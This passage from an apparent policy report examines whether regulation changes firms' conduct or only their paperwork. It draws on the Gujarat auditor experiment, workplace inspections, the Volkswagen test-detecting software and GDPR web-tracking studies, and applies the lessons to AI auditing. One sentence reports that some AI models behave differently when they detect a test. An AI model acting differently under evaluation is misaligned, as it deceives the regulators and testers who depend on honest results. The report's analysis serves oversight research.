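| File 30%, conduct 10% | €650,000 | €550,000 | €450,000 |

In the first row, the employer keeps the file and hires no readers. Checking every file raises the cost of having no file, but "file only" still costs €150,000. Only more checks on conduct make readers worth hiring. If *s* is the yearly cost of the safeguard, *q* the chance that the regulator catches bad conduct and *F* the fine for it, the safeguard pays when *s* is less than *q* × *F*, whatever the chance of a file check or the fine for a missing file. Here *q* must exceed 8 per cent.

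File checks can change employers' conduct if inspectors read for content. Suppose an honest file names the tool's bias against career gaps, which shows inspectors where to look and raises their chance of catching unread applications from 2 to 10 per cent. An employer with an honest file would then hire readers. But a vague file without readers still costs only €150,000, so the employer chooses that instead. Suppose inspectors also check every file and treat a vague one as missing. Without readers, a vague file then costs €650,000, no file €600,000 and an honest file €550,000. An honest file with readers is cheapest, at €450,000.

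That result requires inspectors who can tell an honest file from a vague one, which the Department of Agriculture's inspectors often could not do. Private auditors could add expertise and allow more visits, but Coglianese and Lazer expect auditors whom firms choose and pay to be at least slightly laxer than government inspectors.

### Reputation, liability and customers

Journalists, rejected applicants and customers can also make bad conduct expensive. This version of the example keeps the original 2 per cent chance of a conduct check and adds three financial incentives, again with invented figures. Each year the employer faces a 2 per cent chance that a journalist reveals the unread applications, costing it €5 million in business, and a 1 per cent chance that rejected applicants win €10 million in court. The employer also recruits for other companies, which will pay it €150,000 more a year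 if their own tests show that people read the applications.

| Yearly gain from hiring readers | In the EU | In a country with no AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fines avoided | €100,000 | €0 |
| Expected loss of business avoided | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Expected damages avoided | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Extra payments from customers | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Total | €450,000 | €350,000 |

Readers cost €400,000 in each place, so the employer hires them only in the EU. It may still use the same file in both places. A firm could therefore announce that it applies EU rules worldwide, and have the same documents everywhere to support the claim, while its conduct improved only in Europe.

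The effect of the customers' €150,000 depends on what they ask for. If their procurement questionnaire asks only whether the employer has a risk file, the employer can earn the money by producing the file, and the gain from hiring readers in the EU falls to €300,000. Reputation and liability also influence a firm only when outsiders can see its conduct or the harm. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so the chance of a successful claim may be far below 1 per cent. A firm whose product visibly injures people faces a greater risk of claims and damage to its reputation.

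The model treats a firm as a single decision-maker that knows all these probabilities. Real managers may overestimate the chance of a fine, especially when a law is new, and buy a safeguard that the arithmetic doesn't justify. They may also copy competitors without doing the arithmetic, as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

### Predictions that data could refute

| Theory | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
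|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Firms' documents grow alike while their conduct stays varied | Conduct converges along with the documents |
| Symbolic compliance | Regulators accept structures as proof, most often where they cannot observe conduct | Regulators regularly penalise firms with complete files because the safeguards don't work |
| Power's audit argument | Firms pass audits of their control systems while their products fail direct tests | Audit results closely match direct tests |
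| Goodhart's law | A document predicts good conduct less well once the law requires it | It predicts conduct as well as before |
| Management-based regulation | Firms that must plan find and fix hazards that similar exempt firms miss | The two groups fix hazards equally often |
| Inspection model | Costly safeguards spread when checks on conduct increase, and not when regulators merely check that files exist | More checks that files exist are enough to spread them |

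Decoupling is the hardest of these theories to refute, because a researcher can call any gap between policy and practice decoupling and explain the absence of a gap by saying that outside pressure was too weak to cause one. A fairer test would use Meyer and Rowan's claim that decoupling is more common where outsiders find results hard to judge. If they are right, gaps should be wider for a duty such as "appropriate" risk management than for one whose result anyone can check, such as a notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot.

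Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules for the same hard-to-judge risks, but concede that a regulator who can't measure results may also struggle to recognise good management. To find out whether firms under such rules plan in earnest or only produce documents, researchers need to compare firms that face a planning duty or an inspection with similar firms that don't, and to look at conduct or harm rather than published policies. Researchers have made such comparisons outside AI, in field tests of inspection and auditing.

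## Experiments and outcome studies from other regulated industries

The most informative field test took place in Gujarat, a state in western India, where researchers changed who paid the pollution auditors and then measured the factories' conduct by the pollution at their outlets. Other studies have measured an outcome, worker injuries, after workplace inspections, and some have measured toxic releases after laws required factories to plan how to reduce them. None of these studies followed a firm across borders, so they can't show whether firms extend rules to other countries.

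### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sends a report to the state's pollution board. The system also has safeguards that look strict. The board recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates.

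Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the plants they audit. Working with the board, they took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills, and put a random half under new rules for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings (called "back-checks"). In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

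Audit reports on the plants that stayed under the old rules were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile mill costs roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the samples.

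Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules than at their other clients, so the reform didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen a discharge will use up in a river, that is a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. In back-checks, plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30.

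Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report put mainly those plants at risk of severe penalties. According to its records, the board issued a closure warning or an order cutting off power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was above ten times the limit. Plants closer to the limit had little reason to cut their pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance, so a regulator who counted compliant plants would have missed most of the improvement.

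The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because it depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine, because those plants had records of violations. They also changed several things at once and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, suggesting that the bonus mattered, but no control group received the other changes without it. They doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, since an auditor could have taken the money and still filed false reports. The two-year experiment may also have been too short for plants to learn how to corrupt the people doing the back-checks.

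### More inspections

Alongside the audit reform, the same researchers ran an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for a random set of plants, with the extra visits also assigned at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). An earlier version of the paper, by Duflo and colleagues, reports that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. The plants complied only slightly more, even though the policy had succeeded by the regulator's usual indicators.

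Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers estimate that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This is consistent with the inspection model, in which extra visits matter only if they raise the chance of a costly penalty.

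Random inspections did better in California, where the state's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had no inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected firms (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or cut jobs.

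Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. Levine also explained that the team counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that the law requires firms to keep, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's reasons for recording claims. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order firms to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even as the workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled after regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records. Anyone who counts AI incidents from developers' own reports will face the same problem, since a developer that starts looking harder will report more.

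The agency chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it had chosen from, so they matched comparison firms by industry, region and size. Because the study was therefore not quite a randomised trial, a Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence "moderate". A later study of a federal programme that randomly allocated some inspections supports the result. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over the five years after an inspection, or 2.4 fewer per workplace. They estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many.

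Random inspections worked in American workplaces but did little in Gujarat, perhaps partly because of who bears the harm. An injury costs the employer insurance premiums and lost production, and Levine estimated, very roughly, that one inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. An inspector who points out an unguarded saw may therefore be giving the employer useful advice, but a mill gains nothing from cleaner water downstream. This explanation is a guess, because penalties and the quality of inspectors also differed. If it is right, a hiring tool is more like the mill, because the people it wrongly rejects bear most of the harm, while a chatbot that gives paying customers wrong answers is more like the saw, because the firm may lose those customers.

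### Planning laws and certified management systems

The AI Act relies heavily on duties to plan and document, which neither the Indian nor the American experiments tested. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that adopted such duties for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, Bennear compared changes in releases at plants under these laws with changes at other plants. This comparison is a better test than the before-and-after figures from Massachusetts.

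Plants under planning laws cut their total releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to undertake source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less waste. This is the best evidence that requiring firms to plan can change how they operate, and it counts against the strongest version of the complaint that such rules produce only paperwork.

But the states chose to adopt these laws, and those that did may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. Bennear also had to rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their own releases, while *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* and the audit experiment had outside measurements of pollution. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programmes, closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases,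 depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant may also stop reporting a chemical once its use falls below a threshold. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) used Massachusetts data to examine how such thresholds affect researchers' conclusions.

Firms can also adopt a management system without a law requiring it and pay a certifier to confirm that they have it. The best-known environmental example is ISO 14001, a standard that sites anywhere in the world can use. A certified site sets its own environmental goals, assesses its progress and corrects problems. Coglianese and Nash cite a warning that the standard guarantees no particular level of performance and gives the public no information for judging a site's performance. ISO 14001 has spread partly through contracts. Ford, for example, announced in 1999 that its suppliers would have to be certified.

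Certified sites may well be cleaner than others for reasons other than the certificate. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, where managers ranged from "true believers", who looked for ways to do more than the law required, to laggards, who resisted even their basic legal duties. If the true believers are the first to seek certificates, certified mills will look better even if the standard changes nothing. Levine described a starker version of this problem in an American scheme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the scheme's methods and the methods have no effect. Some firms' injury rates will still fall by chance, and only those firms can join, so the members will appear to have improved.

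A fairer test would look at suppliers that sought certification only because Ford demanded it. Even then, each site chooses and pays its certifier, which creates the same conflict of interest that the auditors in Gujarat had. The same caution applies to certificates for the AI Act's one published standard, on quality management.

### A safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a machine is safe to operate. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written it with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

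*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry commissioned by the British government, concluded that the Nimrod aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry found that the work therefore became essentially a tick-box exercise, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

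Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The one that was produced may even have made things worse by letting people believe someone had looked for the danger, though one crash can't establish that. When the government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, Haddon-Cave welcomed its plan for a new approach to safety cases.

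Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer a way to describe this kind of failure. They distinguish "safety work", meaning activities in an organisation whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", meaning the prevention of injury itself. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may help to prevent injuries but also serves other purposes. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical commentary, lists the paper's four kinds of safety work. This report adds the examples from a firm with a hiring tool.

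| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirm that the organisation values safety | A speech by the chief executive on responsible AI |
| Demonstrated | Prove safety to outsiders | A risk file for customers and regulators |
| Administrative | Set and follow rules | A sign-off before each software update |
| Physical | Change the working environment | A screen that makes recruiters open each rejected application |

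Three of the four can go on for years without changing how the tool treats an applicant. They can still be useful, since a sign-off may stop a bad update, but each can make people safer only if it is linked to the product in some way. *Smoke Screen Safety* objects that the list leaves out what matters most, helping people deal with risk.

In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed safety staff at work. The staff mostly did social, demonstrated and administrative safety work. They had more trouble getting physical changes made, because line managers' objectives took priority over their advice, and many could not say what a given task was meant to achieve. Provan and colleagues therefore found something like decoupling within safety jobs themselves. The study covered procedures and conduct but did not measure injuries, so it can't show that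 workplaces with more paperwork were more dangerous.

The distinction is awkward for regulators as well as firms. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a talk for the Australian workplace regulator Comcare, Provan and Rae asked inspectors what evidence they rely on when they regulate management systems hoping to change frontline work.

### Volkswagen passed the test

The Nimrod's safety case was a failed analysis, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a physical test against a numerical limit, the kind of check that ought to be hardest to satisfy on paper. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every new car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity with federal emission standards. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the official test and turned the full emission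 controls on only during the test.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs closely matched the published test procedure. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard on the road. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the US Congress's research service, put the number of affected cars in the United States at nearly half a million.

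The test results accurately described the cars' behavior only in the laboratory, because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would look like. Gujarat's audits had a milder form of the same flaw. Plants and auditors agreed on visit dates in advance, so a mill could run its filters just for the day, although the back-checks were unannounced. AI developers face a further difficulty because some models behave differently when they detect a test, even though nobody designed them to.

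Neither the Nimrod nor Volkswagen says anything about how often documents and safety come apart. Both are famous because they went wrong.

### What went with real change, and what carries over to AI

Firms changed their conduct most clearly where someone measured it and a bad result could cost them money. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about one in ten plants in the sample, so a truthful report of high pollution could lead to a serious penalty. If the regulator had never acted, the same reform would probably have made the reports honest without reducing pollution.

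Independence alone explains less, since the inspectors who made Gujarat's extra visits worked for the state and the Nimrod had an outside adviser. Back-checks may have done more. Auditors under Gujarat's old rules, whom the plants still paid, reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a back-check. That comparison was not part of the randomised design, and Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative, but it suggests that even auditors paid by the plants become more careful when someone may repeat their measurements.

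Planning laws are the exception to this pattern, since Bennear found improvement even though they set no fixed limit on results. One likely reason, given by Coglianese and Lazer, is that a review can uncover changes worth making even without the law. AI developers may find such changes when they look for faults that annoy customers, but less often when the safeguard is a team of people reading rejected applications.

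The table applies the four features to the hiring tool and to the most capable general-purpose models.

| Feature | Hiring tool | Most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent payment | A regulator assigns the tester, and a levy on vendors pays | Feasible, but testers need longer assignments to learn a developer's systems |
| Back-checks | A second tester submits new applications without notice | A second tester repeats the tests on a stored copy of the same version |
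| Inspection of conduct | Logs show whether recruiters opened the rejected applications | Inspectors compare safeguards in daily use with those described to the regulator |
| Measured outcomes | The employer interviews a random sample of rejected applicants | Minor harms can be counted, but severe ones are too rare |

Independent payment is the easiest feature to apply to AI, because it depends on who hires the tester and not on the technology. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a lot of time to get to know the client, as in finance. AI testers probably need that time too.

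A back-check works only if the thing being measured stays the same between the two tests. In Gujarat, the typical back-check came ten days after the audit and measured the same pollutants at the same outlet. An AI company may have updated its product by then, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. The developer would have to keep a copy of the version the first tester used, and the second tester would have to repeat each question many times. Some of the questions should also be new, to avoid a repeat of the Volkswagen case, in which cars were programmed to detect emissions tests.

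The effect of inspections on safety would be much harder to measure in AI. California's researchers could detect a 9 per cent fall in injuries because injuries are common in dangerous industries and insurers already record them. Suppose that 1 AI developer in 100 causes a serious incident each year, and that a new kind of inspection halves the rate. With 400 inspected developers and 400 others, a researcher would expect two incidents in the first group and four in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even five years of data, with about 10 incidents against 20, would leave some doubt, and far fewer than 800 companies build the most capable models.

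For rare harms, then, a regulator has to measure conduct instead, such as how often a model helps a tester with a dangerous request or how quickly staff shut off a faulty system. These measurements are useful only if the conduct affects the harm, which is hard to confirm when the harm is rare. Privacy is easier to study because a researcher can load a web page from several countries and record which companies it sends data to.

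## Measurements of whether European privacy law reduced web tracking, and where

When someone opens a news page, the browser usually fetches material from other companies' servers, such as an advertisement, a video or an invisible image that counts visitors. Each request gives the other company the visitor's IP address, which counts as personal data under the GDPR. The reply may place a cookie, a small file that lets the company recognise the browser later. Researchers call the software behind such requests a tracker.

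Researchers count trackers by recording the requests a page makes and comparing the addresses with a published list of tracking companies. They can load the same page from another country to check whether the site treats visitors there differently. These counts measure conduct, because they record whether a page contacts tracking companies regardless of what is written in its privacy policy. They don't measure what the companies do with the data afterwards or any harm to visitors.

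EU law allows tracking, but the GDPR and the older ePrivacy Directive together require a site to get consent before it connects a visitor to most trackers, which is why European visitors see so many cookie banners. The directive had required consent for cookies since 2009, but the GDPR set a higher standard for valid consent and raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

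### The same sites loaded from ten countries

Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, set up identical virtual computers in Germany, Spain, Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and California. In January 2025 each computer visited the same 525 globally popular sites and stayed on each for 60 seconds without clicking anything. Of these, 420 loaded properly in all ten countries.

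The 420 sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when visited from Germany and Spain and 9.7 when visited from the other eight countries, so EU visitors encountered 50.5 per cent fewer. The average was lowest in Germany, at 4.2, and highest in California, at 11.7. Locally popular sites differed far more, from 0.9 connections on German sites to 14.1 on Australian ones, but those figures compare different sites, so they are weaker evidence of how one firm treats people in two places.

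The computers never clicked on the consent banners, so these figures describe what a site does by default. In the EU, ignoring a banner counts as refusing consent, while in California a site may track visitors until they opt out. To measure the effect of ignoring the banners, Yu and colleagues accepted them by hand on a random sample of sites, 36 of which worked in all three countries tested. In Germany, ignoring the banner led to 48.5 per cent fewer connections than accepting it, and in California it led to 21.1 per cent fewer.

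If the German ratio held for all 420 sites, a German visitor who consented would trigger about eight connections, not far below the non-EU average. Most of the trackers therefore seem to load in Germany too once the visitor consents, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to advertisers wanting less data about Germans. But the ratio is based on only 36 sites and could be quite inaccurate.

The banners themselves spread more widely than the low tracking did. The table shows where the 420 sites displayed one.

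| Countries where the site shows a banner | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| All ten | 119 |
| Exactly three | 40 |
| Exactly two | 72 |
| None | 97 |
| Any other number | 92 |

Of the 72 sites that showed a banner in exactly two countries, 68 showed it in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues interpret the 119 sites with banners everywhere, 28 per cent of the total, as a sign of a moderate Brussels effect. But they conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people inside the EU while many of the same sites keep tracking everyone else.

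Even 28 per cent may overstate the Brussels effect. Most of the other countries' laws also call for some notice of tracking, so sites may show banners in Sydney or Los Angeles because of local law alone. A site can also display a banner without blocking its trackers. Across the ten countries, sites with a banner still averaged 7.6 connections, against 9.6 for sites without one.

Yu and colleagues also argue that stronger enforcement explains why users in some countries meet fewer trackers. Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea all require opt-in consent, as the EU does, but visitors there met far more trackers than visitors in Germany and Spain. However, the researchers assigned the enforcement levels themselves, from lists of fines and investigations, and rated only Germany and Spain as high. They rated no EU country as low and no country outside the EU as high, so these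 data can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of the law's wording or the size of the European market.

The study also uses two countries to represent all twenty-seven EU members. Every site on the common list has a .com address. Earlier research cited by Yu and colleagues found that .com sites adapt their notices to the visitor's location, while sites with national addresses tend to follow the rules of their expected audience. The sample may therefore exaggerate how common geofencing is on the web as a whole. Google, whose trackers are among those counted, funded the study.

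### Before and after the law took effect

Despite the gap in 2025, sites may also have cut tracking outside Europe because of the GDPR. Testing this requires data from before May 2018. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that loads each site about twice a month. They counted the third-party domains each site contacted and, separately, those that sent back a cookie.

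They sorted the sites by where the operator and the audience were located, because the GDPR applies unless both are outside the EU. The table shows the sudden change in each group when the law took effect, after allowing for that group's existing trend.

| Operator | Audience | Third-party domains | Domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | −4.9% | −6.5% |
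| Outside the EU | In the EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The GDPR did not require anything of the sites in the bottom row, which make up 62 per cent of all the sites. Peukert and colleagues therefore describe the falls in that row as the first large-scale evidence of a Brussels effect in privacy law.

The GDPR had a small, brief effect on sites outside its reach. The number of third-party domains they contacted fell by 2.2 per cent, or about a third of one domain, since a site typically contacted about 15. By October 2018 their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level, and by November they were contacting more domains than just before the law took effect. Where the GDPR did apply, the total number of domains also started rising again, but the cut in cookies lasted.

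Some of the sites in the bottom row may have thought the law covered them. Peukert and colleagues note that in 2018 firms outside the EU had little guidance on when a website "targets" Europeans. Cutting trackers for fear of a European fine is different from choosing one standard because two would cost more. Peukert and colleagues also had to infer audiences from web addresses, languages and incomplete traffic data, so some of these sites probably did have European visitors.

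The archive's computers are in California, so a site that varied its pages by location would have shown them its American version. The table therefore largely misses protections that sites kept for visitors in Europe. The 4.5 per cent fall on foreign sites with European audiences was also measured on pages shown to American visitors, so it too is evidence that sites extended protections beyond Europe, although the law applied to their dealings with Europeans. Peukert and colleagues again found falls in both the EU and the United States when they replaced the archive data with data from real browsers in both places.

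The study has no control group, because any website in the world might have reacted to the GDPR, so some other event in late May 2018 could have caused part of the fall. The researchers did check piracy sites, which have little reason to worry about privacy law, and found no significant change there.

Less popular sites made most of the cuts in tracking. Among the 599 sampled sites in the world's top 1,000, the estimated reductions were mostly smaller or absent, though there were too few sites to be sure. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues, who looked only at very popular sites, found so much geofencing.

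### Tracking grew, but less at European publishers

Over a longer period, tracking increased both in Europe and elsewhere. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, used reports from real users' browsers to count trackers on 294 publishers' sites from May 2017 to December 2019. The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 before the law to 22.8 after it at publishers they classed as European, and from 9.3 to 19.4 at the others.

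The researchers assume that without the GDPR, European publishers would have added about 10.1 trackers, as many as the others did. That would have brought them to 26.7, but they had 22.8, so the law's estimated effect is 3.9 fewer trackers per publisher, or 14.8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.1 fewer.

The rise in this study is compatible with the falls that Peukert and colleagues found. Those falls are sudden breaks in an upward trend, and on sites the law did not cover, the simple average still rose from 15.3 domains before the GDPR to 15.7 after it.

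The studies also make different comparisons. Suppose a newspaper site in Ohio has mostly American readers. Yu and colleagues would load it from Berlin and Los Angeles on roughly the same date and compare the two visits. Peukert and colleagues would load it from California and compare visits before and after May 2018. Miller and colleagues would put it in their control group, count the trackers its readers' browsers encountered, and compare the growth in that number with the growth at a German newspaper.

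If the Ohio newspaper had applied the GDPR's rules to all its readers, comparing Berlin with Los Angeles would show no gap, while comparing over time would show a fall in tracking. Comparing it with the German newspaper would understate the law's effect, because the Ohio newspaper would have changed as well. Extending the rules to all readers therefore pushes the estimate by Miller and colleagues towards zero.

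To check for this, Miller and colleagues compared EU users on European publishers' sites with American users on other publishers' sites. They found 2.9 fewer trackers and concluded that there was little spillover. Their estimate depends more on which publishers they include than on which comparison group they use. In a wider sample of 29,735 sites, the law reduced tracking by about one tracker per site, which is close to the difference of roughly 0.8 of a domain between the top and bottom rows of the table above. The 294 publishers in the main sample may be unusual because they had to appear in the data in all 32 months.

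The control group also started with far fewer trackers, so some of its faster growth may have been catching up. But Miller and colleagues found that the two groups had probably followed similar trends before the law.

The law seems to have most affected trackers that raise privacy concerns. Relative to the control group, European publishers used 2.2 fewer trackers whose providers disclose that they both collect and share personal data. They did not clearly reduce advertising trackers, which bring in revenue. Miller (2025) reports in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, an article about the research, that tracking fell after Google received a €50 million fine in 2019 and later rebounded, as one would expect if sites were responding to the perceived risk of a penalty.

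Miller also writes that most users click "accept all". This may be one reason why the reduction was about 15 per cent in data from real browsers but about 50 per cent in visits by computers that never clicked. The default setting changed a good deal more than most Europeans' actual exposure to tracking did. (How far sites respect a refusal is a separate matter.)

### Mobile apps

Phone apps changed less than websites. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) compared nearly a million free Android apps that an earlier study had collected from the British app store in 2017 with about a million they downloaded in early 2020, when Britain still followed EU law. They searched each app's code for web addresses belonging to tracking companies.

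The median app contained 9 such addresses in 2017 and 11 in 2020. The share of apps with at least one rose from 88 to 91 per cent. In both years the median app had code from five tracking companies, and about 15 per cent of apps had code from more than ten. News apps had the most, with a median of seven companies. The median for children's apps fell from six to five.

Finding code that could contact a tracker is weaker evidence of tracking than observing a connection. An app that waits for consent before it sends any data contains the same tracker addresses as one that starts tracking at once, so this method would miss the change the law was most likely to produce. Because only a third of the 2017 apps were still in the store in 2020, the figures mostly compare different apps. Without a country outside the GDPR for comparison, Kollnig and colleagues can't say whether tracking would have grown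 faster if there had been no law, and they don't claim to measure the law's effect.

Still, many people expected the GDPR to make app developers share data with fewer companies, and these figures contain no evidence that it did.

### Google's share of the tracking market

The GDPR may also have favoured the largest tracking company. According to Peukert and colleagues, websites' use of Google's services fell by about 2.4 per cent after the law took effect, but Google gained market share because its competitors together lost more. Its share across all services rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7 per cent. Its share of analytics, the tools that tell a site how people use it, rose by 1.4 points, from 39 per cent. Google lost share in video players and in services that deliver web content, which are less closely tied to personal data.

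A website can be jointly liable for privacy violations by the trackers it uses. Peukert and colleagues suggest that sites therefore preferred a large supplier with the lawyers to defend its practices. Google could also ask a user once for consent to many of its services, while a small company's request covered only one.

The market became slightly more concentrated. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The score rose 16 points from 951, or less than 2 per cent. Other research that Peukert and colleagues cite followed only the top sites in each country and found that concentration rose 17 per cent.

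The other studies give less support for a shift towards large companies. Miller and colleagues found that trackers from companies with high market shares accounted for more than half of the reduction at European publishers. In apps, Kollnig and colleagues found that concentration rose slightly if every app counted equally and fell slightly if popular apps counted for more. The evidence is therefore stronger for a short-term gain for Google on the web in 2018 than for a lasting change in the whole market.

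### Which privacy terms American users received

Companies also rewrote their privacy policies in 2018. Google and Facebook announced new terms that applied worldwide, and commentators took this as proof of a Brussels effect. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) tested whether other companies had done the same by tracking the privacy policies of 693 websites week by week from November 2017 to October 2019. The sample included 357 popular American sites with operators outside the EU, and the rest were German and British sites for comparison.

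Many of the American sites changed their policies around May 2018, but only a small minority gave American users terms that complied with the GDPR. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites but didn't change the American one. WhatsApp published a new policy on its German site in April 2018, while its American policy stayed the same from 2016 until 2020. Pinterest showed everyone the same text, but that text gave only users in Europe the right to obtain their data, have it deleted or object to its use. A researcher who counted matching documents would have wrongly concluded that Pinterest had extended these rights to Americans.

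ProMarket's summary of the study describes Google and Facebook as outliers and adds that online services generally find it cheap to treat users in different countries differently. Frankenreiter doubts that the cost of running two systems explains why a few firms chose global terms. Those firms may have wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy.

A company might treat its American users better than its privacy policy requires, though the privacy professionals whom Frankenreiter interviewed thought this very unlikely. But an analysis of privacy policies could not have detected the small fall in third-party connections outside the EU, because a site can remove a tracker without rewriting its policy.

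A privacy policy can also affect conduct, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its published promises. Facebook extended a GDPR-inspired policy to Americans, but its handling of consent for face recognition did not match that policy. This was among the FTC complaints that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019.

### How far the protections travelled

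Most of the protection stayed in Europe. On popular sites in 2025, a visitor who ignored the consent banner encountered about half as many trackers in Germany or Spain as elsewhere. Outside Europe, up to 28 per cent of those sites showed a banner, and a small minority of American firms offered European privacy terms. Tracking also fell outside the law's reach in 2018, but by less than half as much as inside it, and that drop disappeared within months.

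This broadly fits the extend-or-split model. Removing trackers everywhere is expensive because they earn money, and a site can easily switch them on or off according to the visitor's location. Companies sell tools for doing this. In 24 per cent of the visits to popular sites that Yu and colleagues recorded, the site contacted a geolocation address belonging to OneTrust, which supplies consent banners. A large site that can buy a location check cheaply has almost no reason to lose advertising revenue by removing trackers in countries that don't require it. A small site earns less from each foreign market and may find it simpler to remove a few trackers for everyone, which would explain why less popular sites made most of the cuts in 2018.

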